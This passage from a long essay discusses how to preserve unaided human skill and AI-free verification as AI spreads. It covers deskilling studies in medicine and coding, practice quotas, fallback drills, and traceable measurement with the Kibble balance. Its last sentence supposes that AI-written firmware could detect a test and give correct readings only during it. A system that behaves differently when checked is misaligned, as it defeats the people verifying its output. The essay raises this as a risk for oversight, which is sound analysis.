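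A Norwegian trial had a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI and was 36.3 percent afterwards. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' rates before and after AI were not significantly different.

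| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, each with more than 2,000 past colonoscopies | 6 with more than 1,000 and 7 with 100 to 1,000 |
| Examinations | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013, about a third of them with AI |
| Design | Review of past records | Trial planned in advance, with the phases in a fixed order |
| Timing of the unaided test | While the doctors used AI on other days | After the doctors had stopped using AI |
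| Measure | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, by the doctor's estimate |
| Unaided detection by experienced doctors | 28.4% before, 22.4% after | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |
| Odds of detection after AI, relative to before (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

Timing may explain the difference. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss is temporary and disappears once the AI has gone. In that case the Polish doctors still knew how to spot an adenoma but had stopped looking as hard, perhaps because they had grown used to a machine doing it for them. Budzyń and colleagues favour a similar explanation, that doctors become less motivated and focused, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when AI was helping.

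Three months is a short time in which to lose a skill built up over an average of 27.6 years. Budzyń and colleagues argue that their result does not reflect some unrelated change over time, because the skills of experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in so short a period. The same reasoning also makes a true loss of skill less likely.

The patients may have changed instead. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the four centres used the freed capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. Examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't record how long each inspection took, so they couldn't tell whether doctors were rushing. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of the study, the Stanford gastroenterologist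 Zhou (2025) says some differences between the two groups of patients probably remained.

The detection rate with AI supports that suspicion. In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations with the AI switched on, down from 28.4 percent before it was introduced, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. According to an analysis of 20 trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI should have raised detection by about 8 percentage points. Either the doctors had become so passive that the AI could not make up for it, or something about the patients or the pace of work lowered detection with and without AI.

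The fall was also uneven. Among the five women in the group, detection dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. Among the 14 men, it dropped from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, which could be chance. Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, and unusually high scores tend to be lower on a second measurement even when nothing has changed. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same.

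The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. Its non-significant result does not rule out a real loss, since the lower end of the interval for experienced doctors corresponds to a detection rate of roughly 23 percent, close to the Polish figure. These doctors had also gained nothing from the AI while they used it, so they may never have come to rely on it. The measure excludes the smallest polyps, where a loss might appear first. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. That phase came about 17 months after the first, long enough for ordinary learning to hide some deskilling.

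Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI arrived, although learning over so long a period could again have hidden a loss. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats the Polish result as grounds for a hypothesis rather than proof of it. Budzyń and colleagues describe their work in much the same way. The colonoscopy studies make it plausible that attention slackens quickly, but they give little reason to think that experienced doctors lose the underlying ability within months.

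Some doctors reject the word "deskilling". In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise spotting polyps less and turn their attention to other parts of the examination. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities that doctors need when AI is absent or misleading. That view may be sensible in medicine, where the aim is a healthy patient, but it is less reassuring for a human-operable base, which exists to supply those abilities.

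### Losses that nobody notices

People who lose a skill are often unaware of it. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but their flying fell below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate on every manoeuvre.

The same can happen to a whole organisation. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied an accounting firm that had used software for years to keep track of fixed assets such as buildings and machinery. When the firm stopped using the software, its accountants found they had forgotten how to do this routine work. Neither they nor their managers had expected the loss, because the software kept producing good accounts. The study covers only one firm and does not measure how fast the skill was lost,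 but it involves desk work without time pressure, which is closer to most scientific checking than flying a plane is.

Scientific American reports a survey in which 77 percent of US physicians and 70 percent of nurses feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. But doctors can't tell from a general worry which skills they have already lost. Only a test without AI help can show that, and few workplaces have a reason to run one while the automation is working.

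### Never-skilling

Beginners who train with machines may acquire little of the skill that experts stand to lose, even if their results during training are good. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 software engineers, most of them junior. Each had about 35 minutes to write two small programs using a software library that was new to them. One group had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request, and the other had none. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the other group averaged 67 percent. The AI group had finished the programs about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

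The largest gap was on questions about debugging, or finding out why a program fails. Engineers without AI had made more errors during the task, and the researchers suspect that fixing those errors taught them to debug. If so, beginners who use AI miss experience that would prepare them to check its work.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Twelve engineers had it write or repair most of their code, and their groups averaged below 40 percent. Twelve others asked it for explanations, and their groups averaged 65 percent or more, about the same as the engineers without AI. But these groups were tiny, and the engineers chose their own approach, so the more capable ones may simply have asked better questions. They took the quiz right after the task, so the results don't show whether the gap would have lasted.

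A school experiment provides better evidence on this point, because the researchers decided what kind of help each student had. Bastani and colleagues ran it at a high school in Turkey and reported it in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with only textbooks and notes, another had a program much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had a tutoring version that gave hints but not answers.

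KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary program solved 48 percent more practice problems than students who worked alone, but scored 17 percent worse on a later test without AI. Students with the guided tutor did about as well on the test as those who had worked alone, despite solving 127 percent more practice problems. A school that ranked the three groups by their practice results would have misjudged how well they could do without AI.

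Other studies are more encouraging. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a single learning session raised students' unaided test scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI added roughly a quarter of that. Part of the gain remained a week later. Students with AI were more likely to break the rules of the first test, and the gain shrank to 0.15 standard deviations when the researchers excluded those who admitted doing so. In medicine, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025) that doctors who trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than those who trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, too few to rule out differences in talent.

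Much of the disagreement seems to depend on whether learners ask AI for answers or for help finding them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which AI improved immediate results but harmed later unaided work. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. The review also notes that researchers in many of these experiments assign access to AI at random but let participants choose how to use it, so comparisons between styles of use do not establish cause.

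*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has a similar limitation. Its participants solved logic puzzles in three phases, with AI available only in the second. In the third, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Weaker players may have been more likely to ask, so the researchers also built a statistical model to separate initial ability from later change.

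The effect may also depend on what learners expect to face afterwards. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. The study could only infer AI use from patterns in practice records. The more a person's record looked like AI use, the more slowly their skill tended to grow. This was not true of people who had reached two elite competitions. One explanation is that qualifying for these competitions screens out people who let AI replace their practice.

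### Rates of decay, and the missing scientists

This evidence doesn't give a rate of skill loss that could be used to plan a base. Gan and Gan's formula for the size of a reserve depends on *q*, the share of capability that survives each period without practice. To estimate *q*, researchers would have to test the same people several times over months or years without practice, and none of these studies did that.

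Guessing the formula's decay rate from the Polish figures could give a very misleading result. Detection fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent of examinations, or to 79 percent of its earlier level. If doctors lost the same share every three months, after a year they would find an adenoma in only 28.4 × 0.79⁴, or about 11 percent, of examinations. The longer studies show no such collapse. If AI did cause the Polish fall, the most likely pattern is a quick change of habit that then levels off, rather than a steady rate of decay.

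The order in which skills fade is clearer than the speed. People may become less attentive within three months of starting to work with a reliable helper, but their attention can probably recover. Memory for procedures and the ability to diagnose faults decline within about four months without practice. Well-learned handling skills last longer, though they lose precision. This order is unfortunate for a human-operable base, because checking depends more on diagnosis than on handling skills.

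None of the studies described here tested research scientists. The closest groups were engineers and competitive programmers, and their results may not apply to scientists. Scientists can usually look up a procedure they have forgotten, which a pilot in trouble cannot do. But even without AI, a scientist may meet a particular kind of problem only once a year, so they get less routine practice to maintain the skill. Science also has no routine measure of skill like a doctor's adenoma detection rate, so a decline could go unnoticed for years.

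Studies of today's experts also cannot establish how well their successors would do. The pilots studied by Casner and colleagues had all learned to fly by hand before they relied on automation, and the researchers warn that their findings might not hold if airlines cut back that early training. Beginners who delegate their first analyses to AI would have less skill to retain.

A fairly simple direct test would have researchers look for planted errors in data sets before their laboratory hands its analysis to AI, and again a year later without AI's help. Such a study needs people who do not yet rely on AI, and they are becoming harder to find. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this problem has already affected trials in their own field, because some of the doctors working without AI may have used it before and lost some of their unaided skill. That would make the AI look better than it is.

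## How could unaided skill be kept and passed on?

If skills fade through disuse, the obvious remedy is to make people do some of their work without AI. In a mild version of this rule, the US Federal Aviation Administration recommends that airline pilots fly by hand more often when the workload is low. Casner and colleagues found that pilots left to themselves may do little hand flying.

### Practice quotas

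Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, tried to calculate how much unaided work would be enough. Their model follows two quantities between 0 and 1, human capability *H* and the share *D* of tasks that people delegate to AI:

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*A* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + *δD*²(1 − *D*)

In the first equation, people learn at rate *α* from the tasks they still do themselves. They learn slowly when they have almost no skill to build on and when they are close to mastery. The constant *ε*, set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill start learning. People forget at rate *β*, in proportion to how much they delegate. In the second equation, *A* is the AI's capability. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, at a speed set by *γ*. They also delegate more when others do, and *δ* sets the strength of this effect.

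Together the equations produce a vicious circle in which people who delegate lose skill, fall further behind the AI, and so have more reason to delegate. In a simulation of 100 people, capability stayed above 0.8 as long as *A* was below 0.8, but it was 0.59 when *A* was 0.85 and 0.16 when *A* was 0.9. Park and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.85 and describe it as a hypothesis, since nobody has observed such a collapse. They estimate *A* by dividing an AI system's test scores by those of human experts, which puts GPT-4 just past the threshold in March 2023. Once *A* reaches 1, the model always ends in complete dependence unless something limits delegation.

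A quota is such a limit. With *A* at 0.9, the simulation gave these results:

| Tasks people must do without AI | Final human capability |
|---|---|
| No quota | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

In Park and colleagues' simulation, people under a 20 percent quota lost more than 60 percent of their initial capability, which was about 0.8. This contradicts the paper's claim that such a quota would "preserve the majority of human capability". Capability under that quota was 92 percent higher than with no quota, but only the 40 percent quota kept it above 0.5, the level that the paper treats as resilient.

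The figures also depend on numbers that nobody has measured. Park and colleagues estimated *β* from four earlier studies, including the Turkish school experiment and the Polish colonoscopy study. Each supplied a single drop in performance, and a curve with one adjustable rate can always be fitted exactly to one point. Some of the inputs are also doubtful. The model treats the Polish fall as purely a loss of skill, and a 38 percent failure rate on a test of pilots as a 38 percent loss of capability. The resulting rates run from 0.002 a month to 0.047 a session, but the simulation's baseline uses none of them. The researchers instead chose 0.03 for *β*, 0.05 for *α*, and 0.5 for both *γ* and *δ*, and the simulation's time steps have no fixed length.

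The researchers estimated *α* and *β* together only once, from school mathematics scores in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. They used internet access as a stand-in for delegation and got 0.013 for *α* and 0.004 for *β*. The fit is close, but they concede it cannot show that technology caused scores to fall.

The first equation is simple enough to show how much hangs on these two rates. Suppose that a rule fixes the share of tasks people do themselves at *p*. Capability then settles where learning balances forgetting, at roughly

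*H* = 1 − (*β*/*α*)(1 − *p*)/*p*.

Capability falls almost to zero unless *p*, the share of tasks people do themselves, is greater than *β*/(*α* + *β*). That minimum is 38 percent with the simulation's values and 24 percent with those from the school scores. To keep half of full capability, people would have to do 55 percent of tasks with the first set of values or 38 percent with the second. A 20 percent share is too small either way. The simulated quota probably did better because the simulation assumes that AI can do only 70 percent of tasks, so people also got practice from the rest. As AI learns to do those tasks too, the quota would have to grow.

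*A* does not appear in the same formula, so if a quota holds, it works equally well however far AI surpasses people at the tasks in question. Recovery looks easier than the paper suggests. Park and colleagues say that people who had lost everything would need about 2,000 steps without AI to get back to half of full capability. With their baseline values, the equation gives about 92 steps, which is roughly how long it takes for the capability of someone who delegates everything to fall from 0.8 to 0.05.

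A quota for a human-operable base would also have to specify which tasks count. In the model, all practice counts equally, but diagnostic skill seems to fade sooner than skill at routine handling, and a researcher could easily fill a quota with routine work. An hour of practice on planted faults and conflicting readings would be more valuable than an hour of routine work.

### Training beginners without AI

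Quotas maintain skill in people who already have it. For those who don't, Koberda distinguishes productive offloading, which hands drudgery to a machine and leaves the person's competence intact, from premature offloading, which hands over a task that would have taught the person that competence. The same task can be either, depending on who delegates it. An established mathematician loses little by having AI work through a routine calculation, but a student may lose the experience that teaches people to spot a wrong one.

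Koberda therefore proposes that doctoral students alternate between two modes. In independent mode, they work without AI whenever the aim is to develop or assess an ability that AI could exercise for them. In augmented mode, they use AI freely, even aggressively, in their research. The reason for the separation is practical rather than moral. To find out whether a student has acquired an ability, a department has to take away anything that could substitute for it, just as an arithmetic test excludes calculators.

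The doctoral thesis used to provide much of the evidence of unaided skill, since hardly anyone could write a good one without becoming a mathematician. Koberda argues that it no longer does, and would give more weight to the oral defence. Examiners might change an assumption in a theorem and ask what no longer holds, or have the student reconstruct part of an argument. Koberda also describes a related proposal by David Glickenstein, which would keep timed qualifying examinations free of AI and use separate tasks to test whether students can audit and correct machine-assisted work. The ability to audit and correct such work is close to what a human-operable base needs. Koberda warns that oral examinations also reward confidence and fluency in the language, so a department should not rely on one alone.

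Heidari and Mohseni apply a similar rule to all the sciences. They say beginners should carry out a field's methods, and find and fix their own errors, without AI until they are competent. Senior researchers would judge when a student is competent, instead of counting repetitions, and could then let the student use more AI. The rule covers only AI that does the student's work, so students may still use AI as a tutor.

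Nobody can enforce a rule about how students work once they go home. Heidari and Mohseni accept this and would limit such rules to settings where others can watch people work, such as courses, examinations and supervised training. Elsewhere, they would ask whether people can defend their work without AI. Universities could test this with live analyses, oral defences of methods and critiques of unfamiliar papers. Job talks and replies to reviewers already test it to some extent.

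Nobody has yet compared researchers trained in these ways with others, and Koberda says that finding the right division will take evidence and years of shared experience. In trials with programmers and school pupils, people who had AI supply the answers tended to learn less, which supports the general idea. The main weakness is that a doctorate shows what someone could do on one day, while a base may need that ability 20 years later. The proposals also rely on senior researchers to recognise competence, which becomes harder if their own skills have faded. A department could guard against both problems by having its examiners sit an unaided test from time to time.

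### Testing the reserve

An organisation can have trained people and a written plan and still be unable to manage without AI. According to *The AI Resilience Gap*, human oversight counts as a safeguard only if there are enough staff to take over, they can still do the work without AI, and they practise often enough to keep the human route usable. One of its examples is a financial firm whose AI assistant answers customers' questions. The firm is safe as long as its contact centre could take all the calls. But while the assistant works well, much of the centre looks like waste, and managers will be tempted to cut it. If they do, the firm will no longer be able to carry out its written plan.

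In a second example, a firm has no people to fall back on. It replaces the fixed rules it used to monitor payments with a machine-learned model, then scraps the rules. If the model's accuracy drifts, it still returns answers on time and in the usual format, so the firm gets no signal to switch to a fallback, and it has none to switch to. A base faces the same difficulty, so its staff cannot wait for AI to break down visibly before they start checking it.

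The paper recommends that firms test fallbacks by using them. For a base, a team might check a set of AI claims, some deliberately falsified, without AI and under a realistic deadline. The score would be the share of false claims the team caught and the number of true ones it rejected. Such exercises also provide practice. In Park and colleagues' simulation, making AI unavailable a quarter of the time raised final capability from 0.127 to 0.346, though those figures depend on the same chosen parameters as the quotas.

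Something still has to make organisations run these exercises and report bad results, and Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, considers whether legal liability could. Bauer starts with a client who wants to hire, for example, a radiology group that has kept the skill to catch AI mistakes. The client can't identify such a group from its reports, because AI writes equally good ones for every group. But a group can promise to pay damages whenever a mistake gets through, and this promise costs less for a group that catches more mistakes.

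Suppose that AI makes a mistake in 2 percent of jobs and the promised payment for a missed mistake is £1 million. A group that catches 80 percent of the mistakes expects to pay £4,000 per job, and one that catches 30 percent expects to pay £14,000. If clients pay £9,000 extra per job for the promise, the skilled group gains from offering it and the unskilled group loses, so the promise works as a certificate of skill.

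Few firms could pay such sums, so they buy insurance, which can make the payments less useful for identifying skilled providers. If an insurer covers 90 percent of each payment and charges every group the same premium, the cost difference between the two groups shrinks from £10,000 to £1,000. In Bauer's model, insurance helps clients tell skilled providers from unskilled ones only to the extent that the insurer audits providers and sets premiums accordingly. An audit might inspect training logs, drills and staffing. The insurer won't audit if it must bear the cost alone, because clients and skilled providers get most of the benefit. Bauer suggests a standard for documenting audits so that those who value them can pay for them.

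Records of past performance can't fully replace audits, because they include only the mistakes that somebody caught or later proved. In one of Bauer's examples, a provider who catches 83.8 percent of mistakes therefore appears to catch 89.6 percent.

Bauer works at a compliance firm and has no data from real insurers. In one of Bauer's results, as AI improves, a provider without the skill does nearly as well as one who has kept it, so the certificate is worth its fixed costs only on larger and larger jobs. This is discouraging for a base, because liability would then stop giving providers a financial reason to keep the skill just when few people still had it. Liability also does nothing about false claims that nobody exposes, which are the ones a base most needs to catch. The audit is the part worth borrowing, with a public body or research funder paying for it.

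### Who would volunteer?

All these measures require people to work more slowly than their colleagues. In *Cognitive Debt*, Meng (2026) models why sensible people would do too little of this. The benefits of using AI are immediate, while the harm from lost skill comes later and falls partly on others. In the model, people also judge the risk of an AI failure by how often they have seen one, and lower their estimate after every period without a failure. If they lower it by a tenth each time, ten such periods reduce it to 35 percent of its starting value, even while their growing dependence raises the true risk. The most skilled workers in the model gain the most from AI, so they adopt it fastest and eventually have less unaided skill than others. If this is right, the best candidates for a human-operable base would be the hardest to recruit.

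Meng proposes a tax on AI use that rises with society's dependence on AI. Paying people to practise is a more direct way to staff a base. The tax seems clumsy because it would also discourage harmless uses and would not in itself train anyone.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe how a whole community could lose knowledge. In their model, a good decision requires general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. Someone planning their investments, for example, has to know how bonds work and how much risk they can bear. People learn both through the same effort, and some of what they learn adds to general knowledge. When AI gives accurate personal advice, each person reasonably puts less effort into learning and makes better decisions at first, but general knowledge stops growing. If people cut their effort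 readily enough and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears.

According to a summary from the MIT Stone Center, the remedy in the model is a temporary moratorium on AI agents until public knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on how accurate their advice may be. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) argues that no government could get such a policy adopted. It adds that the collapse depends on how readily people cut their effort, which nobody has measured, and that the model assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge. That last assumption looks weaker now that AI systems solve open problems in mathematics. But knowledge that only AI systems produce and understand would be of little use to people working without them, so the argument about effort still matters for a human-operable base.

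Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, points out that the people in the model are all alike, with nobody who enjoys learning for its own sake, and that its generations do not overlap, so no grandparent teaches a child. Both omissions matter because a human-operable base can survive most people losing their skills, as long as enough people want to keep theirs and have enough time to teach their successors.

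That teaching has usually happened at work, where juniors did the simpler tasks under an expert's supervision. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a model by Ide (2025) in which automating entry-level tasks interrupts the transfer of tacit knowledge and slows long-run growth. Firms have little reason to prevent this, since an expert they train may leave for a competitor. The same may be happening at universities. A researcher told Scientific American that AI can now automate the kind of work she would normally give to graduate students. Koberda reports that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman has stopped taking graduate students because he worries that a conventional project might prepare them for a career that no longer exists. Heidari and Mohseni want universities to reward mentoring in hiring and promotion, judging it by what former students go on to do independently, and want funders to pay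 for the time it takes.

The best evidence on whether people would accept unaided work comes from an experiment that struggled to recruit people willing to do it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, began a study in August 2025 in which a random draw decided whether software developers could use AI on each task. The developers chose their own tasks and earned $50 an hour. More of them than before said they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed withheld some tasks from the study to avoid doing them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI, and another compared working that way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

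METR had paid $150 an hour in an earlier study and thinks the pay cut contributed to the problem, which affected a minority of developers and tasks. So these results do not show that people would refuse unaided work however much they were paid. The developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. A quota could fail in the same way if scientists chose their own unaided tasks, so whoever runs it should pick the tasks.

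Mathematicians are taking up AI as well. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) surveys a week of new papers in two fields to find out how many authors used AI and how they disclosed it. Such disclosures are an uncertain guide to how much mathematicians depend on AI, because some authors may not disclose their use and those who do might have managed without it. Most of today's mathematicians trained before AI could help much, so a base could still recruit from many people with the necessary skills, though there will be fewer of them as they retire.

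### Chess

Chess players have kept their skill for decades after machines made it unnecessary. IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match, and a program on an ordinary phone can now beat anyone. People still learn the game as children, and the best players still earn a living from it. Spectators want to see what a person can do, so stronger machines don't spoil the contest.

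The game's institutions also help. Tournaments forbid computer help during play, and organisers of major events check players for hidden devices. Every serious player has a rating based on unaided games, which falls if they get worse. Chess therefore has the regular public test of unaided skill that science lacks, and players compete for the chance to take it. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, the main international federation allows computer help, so nearly every game at the highest level is a draw.

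Mathematics might survive in a similar way. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász notes that people developed large parts of the subject because they found it beautiful and its questions challenging. Juhász wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but sees no reason to leave problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. Competitions to find the flaw in a false proof could give checking some of the prestige that now goes to discovery.

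Few people would calibrate thermometers or recheck reference data for pleasure, and nobody would pay to watch them. A base could probably rely on volunteers for much of its mathematics, but it would have to pay for most of its measurement, in secure jobs where people are not penalised for working slowly. Chess also shows that people can be skilled without being independent of machines. Strong players prepare with computers and memorise the recommended moves, so they can play well unaided and still share a machine's blind spots. People who learn a science mainly from AI might have the same weakness, even if they passed every examination without AI.

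## Can instruments, standards and experiments be kept free of AI?

Skilled people still need instruments and reasons to trust them. Measurement specialists have spent more than a century developing ways for strangers to trust one another's measurements, and a human-operable base could adopt most of them. Keeping AI out of instrument software is harder, because nearly every modern instrument contains software.

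### How a reading earns trust

Trust in a reading usually rests on traceability, an unbroken chain of calibrations that links the reading to a reference standard, with a stated uncertainty at each step. The US Army, for example, sends its mass standards to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the country's national measurement laboratory, for calibration, then passes calibrated standards on to its own users. Each step adds uncertainty. If the errors at two steps are independent, the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squared uncertainties, so uncertainties of 3 and 4 micrograms combine to give 5 micrograms.

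Until 2019, every such chain for mass ended at a single metal cylinder in a vault near Paris. The kilogram is now defined by the Planck constant, a number from quantum physics that is the same everywhere. The new definition sets it at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The other base units of the metric system are also defined by fixed constants.

The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) coordinates these standards. According to its *Mise en pratique for the definition of the kilogram in the SI* (2021), any laboratory with the means can "realise" the kilogram, which is to establish an object's mass from the definition, without a reference weight. BIPM recognises a method for this only if people can completely describe and understand how it works and can state its full uncertainty. A human-operable base could sensibly require the same of its own instruments.

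Two independent methods currently qualify for realizing the kilogram from its definition. The Kibble balance weighs an object against an electromagnetic force. The other method counts the atoms in a nearly perfect sphere of silicon. Researchers measure the sphere's volume *V* and the width *a* of the cube that repeats throughout the crystal. Each cube holds eight atoms, so the sphere contains 8*V*/*a*³ atoms. Multiplying that number by the mass of one atom gives the sphere's mass.

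Laboratories that realise the kilogram separately don't always agree. In 2017, eight measurements of the Planck constant differed by up to four times their standard uncertainty (Stock and Davidson, 2026, *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*). BIPM explains that these experiments are difficult because each combines many highly accurate absolute measurements, whereas ordinary weighing only measures a small difference between similar objects.

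The laboratories have since compared their results three times. In 2021, Canada's Kibble balance put a one-kilogram standard 3.8 micrograms above BIPM's value for it, and Germany's silicon sphere put it 46.3 micrograms below. The gap between them, about 50 micrograms, was about 2.8 times the combined uncertainty. By 2024 it had narrowed to 28 micrograms, about 1.5 times the combined uncertainty. Until the spread of all the results matches their stated uncertainties, national laboratories base their calibrations on an agreed consensus value. The value in force since March 2026 puts the old cylinder's mass at 1 kilogram minus 12 micrograms, with an uncertainty of 20 micrograms.

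Any competent laboratory can in principle recreate the kilogram, but a laboratory working alone could be wrong by several times its stated uncertainty without knowing it. A human-operable base would therefore need at least two teams, preferably using different methods. Comparing their results would still not reveal an error they all shared, such as one in an AI-written program that every laboratory used.

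The consensus value also still depends on metal cylinders. BIPM keeps 12 platinum-iridium ones as a stable reference. Six are used throughout the year, three are used once a year to check those six, and the last three are used once every five years. Comparing the most-used cylinders with the others shows whether handling has changed their mass. A base could check its thermometers and voltmeters in the same way by buying a few spares.

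### The Kibble balance

The physicist Bryan Kibble conceived this balance in 1975. A coil of wire hangs in it, in a magnetic field. *A LEGO Watt Balance* (Chao, Schlamminger and colleagues, 2014), which uses the instrument's older name, explains its two steps.

In the first step, the operator places an object of mass *m* on the balance and sends a current *I* through the coil, adjusting it until the magnetic force holds up the weight. If *B* is the strength of the field, *L* the length of the wire and *g* the local acceleration due to gravity, then

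*mg* = *BLI*.

This would be enough to find *m* if anyone could measure *B* and *L* precisely, but both are difficult to measure. In the second step, the operator therefore moves the same coil through the same field at speed *v*, which produces a voltage

*V* = *BLv*.

Dividing one equation by the other removes *BL* and leaves

*mgv* = *VI*, so *m* = *VI*/(*gv*).

The left side of *mgv* = *VI* is mechanical power and the right side is electrical power. The quantities on each side come from separate steps, so neither power flows in the experiment. Friction during the movement and the coil's resistance therefore do not affect the result.

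Two quantum effects connect the electrical side to the Planck constant, *h*. When microwaves of frequency *f* shine on a junction between two superconductors, the junction produces a voltage of *hf*/2*e*, where *e* is the charge of an electron. A thin conductor in a strong magnetic field has a resistance of *h*/*e*² divided by a whole number. The laboratory finds the current by passing it through a resistor and measuring the voltage across it. When all this goes into the equation, the electron's charge cancels out:

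*m* = *C f*₁*f*₂*h*/(4*gv*).

Here *C* is a known number that depends on the junctions and the resistor, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the frequencies for the two voltages. The mass now depends on frequencies, a speed, the local gravity and a constant that is the same everywhere.

Chao and colleagues, who worked at NIST and the University of Maryland, built a version from LEGO bricks, plastic pipe, magnets and laser pointers. When they moved the coil, they measured *BL* as 36.65 volts for each metre per second. Holding up a mass of 20.2 grams took a change in current of 5.4125 milliamperes, and the local gravity was 9.80103 metres per second squared. These figures give a mass of 36.65 × 0.0054125 / 9.80103 = 0.02024 kilograms, or 20.24 grams, which is 0.2 percent too high. The researchers did the reverse calculation, using the known mass to find the Planck constant. They put the balance's uncertainty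 at about 1 percent, and the largest source they identify is reading the position of a laser spot against a ruler on the wall.

NIST has also built a tabletop version for professional use. Science News Explores' *This device turns the kilogram’s new definition into a real mass* gives its cost and that of a full-size instrument:

| | LEGO | Tabletop | National laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $650 in parts | About $50,000 | Millions of dollars |
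| Mass measured | Grams | About 10 grams | 1 kilogram |
| Relative uncertainty | 1 percent | A few parts in a million | 1.35 parts in 100 million (NIST, 2024) |
| Operators | One person with some practice | Trained laboratory staff | A team of specialists with PhDs |

The tabletop balance costs about 77 times as much as the LEGO one and is a few thousand times as precise. The national instrument costs at least 40 times as much as the tabletop balance, and its relative uncertainty is perhaps 200 times smaller. At NIST, a voltage standard alone costs about $100,000 and has to be kept in liquid helium. A human-operable base would seldom need the national instrument's extra precision, because most false claims that matter would be wrong by far more than a few parts in a million.

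The LEGO balance needs no reference weight, but its user must still trust the device that measures the voltages. Without a quantum voltage standard, the user depends on someone else to calibrate that device, so electrical calibrations take the place of mass calibrations. Fixed constants let people rebuild a unit from scratch only if they can also build or obtain the equipment that connects it to those constants.

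NIST has delivered a tabletop balance to an Army laboratory in Alabama, the first in the United States to go into use outside NIST. Chao says the aim is for industry to realise mass without relying on NIST's main balance. NIST hopes that engineers will one day operate such a balance as easily as a microwave oven. That would let many more places check a mass independently. It would also produce users who can't tell when the balance has gone wrong, so a human-operable base would need some people who could take it apart.

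### From sample to published number

Even an instrument as simple as the LEGO balance could involve AI at several points. The following table traces a measurement with it. The 2014 design didn't involve AI, so the third column describes what could happen if someone built the same balance now.

| Stage | What happens | How AI could enter | A check without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | The builder buys magnets, lasers and a data-acquisition device | AI designs a chip or runs the factory's calibration | Compare devices from different makers and decades |
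| Firmware | The device turns voltages into numbers 1,000 times a second | AI writes the code inside the device | Connect a known voltage |
| Control software | A laptop adjusts the current to keep the balance level | AI writes the program or replaces it | Adjust the current by hand |
| Analysis | The program filters the readings, calculates speed and fits a line | AI writes the code or decides which readings to discard | Recalculate a sample of raw readings on paper |
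| Reference data | The user looks up local gravity on a government website | AI maintains the database | Time a pendulum |
| Publication | The result goes into a paper | AI drafts the text or copies the number | Compare it with the laboratory notebook |

A fault early in the chain can grow. Suppose the firmware makes every voltage read 1 percent too high. The measured voltage from the moving coil is then 1 percent too high, and so is the current, which the device calculates from the voltage across a resistor. Together, these errors make the calculated mass about 2 percent too high. Putting a trusted weight on the pan would expose the fault, unless the firmware could detect the test and give correct readings during it.

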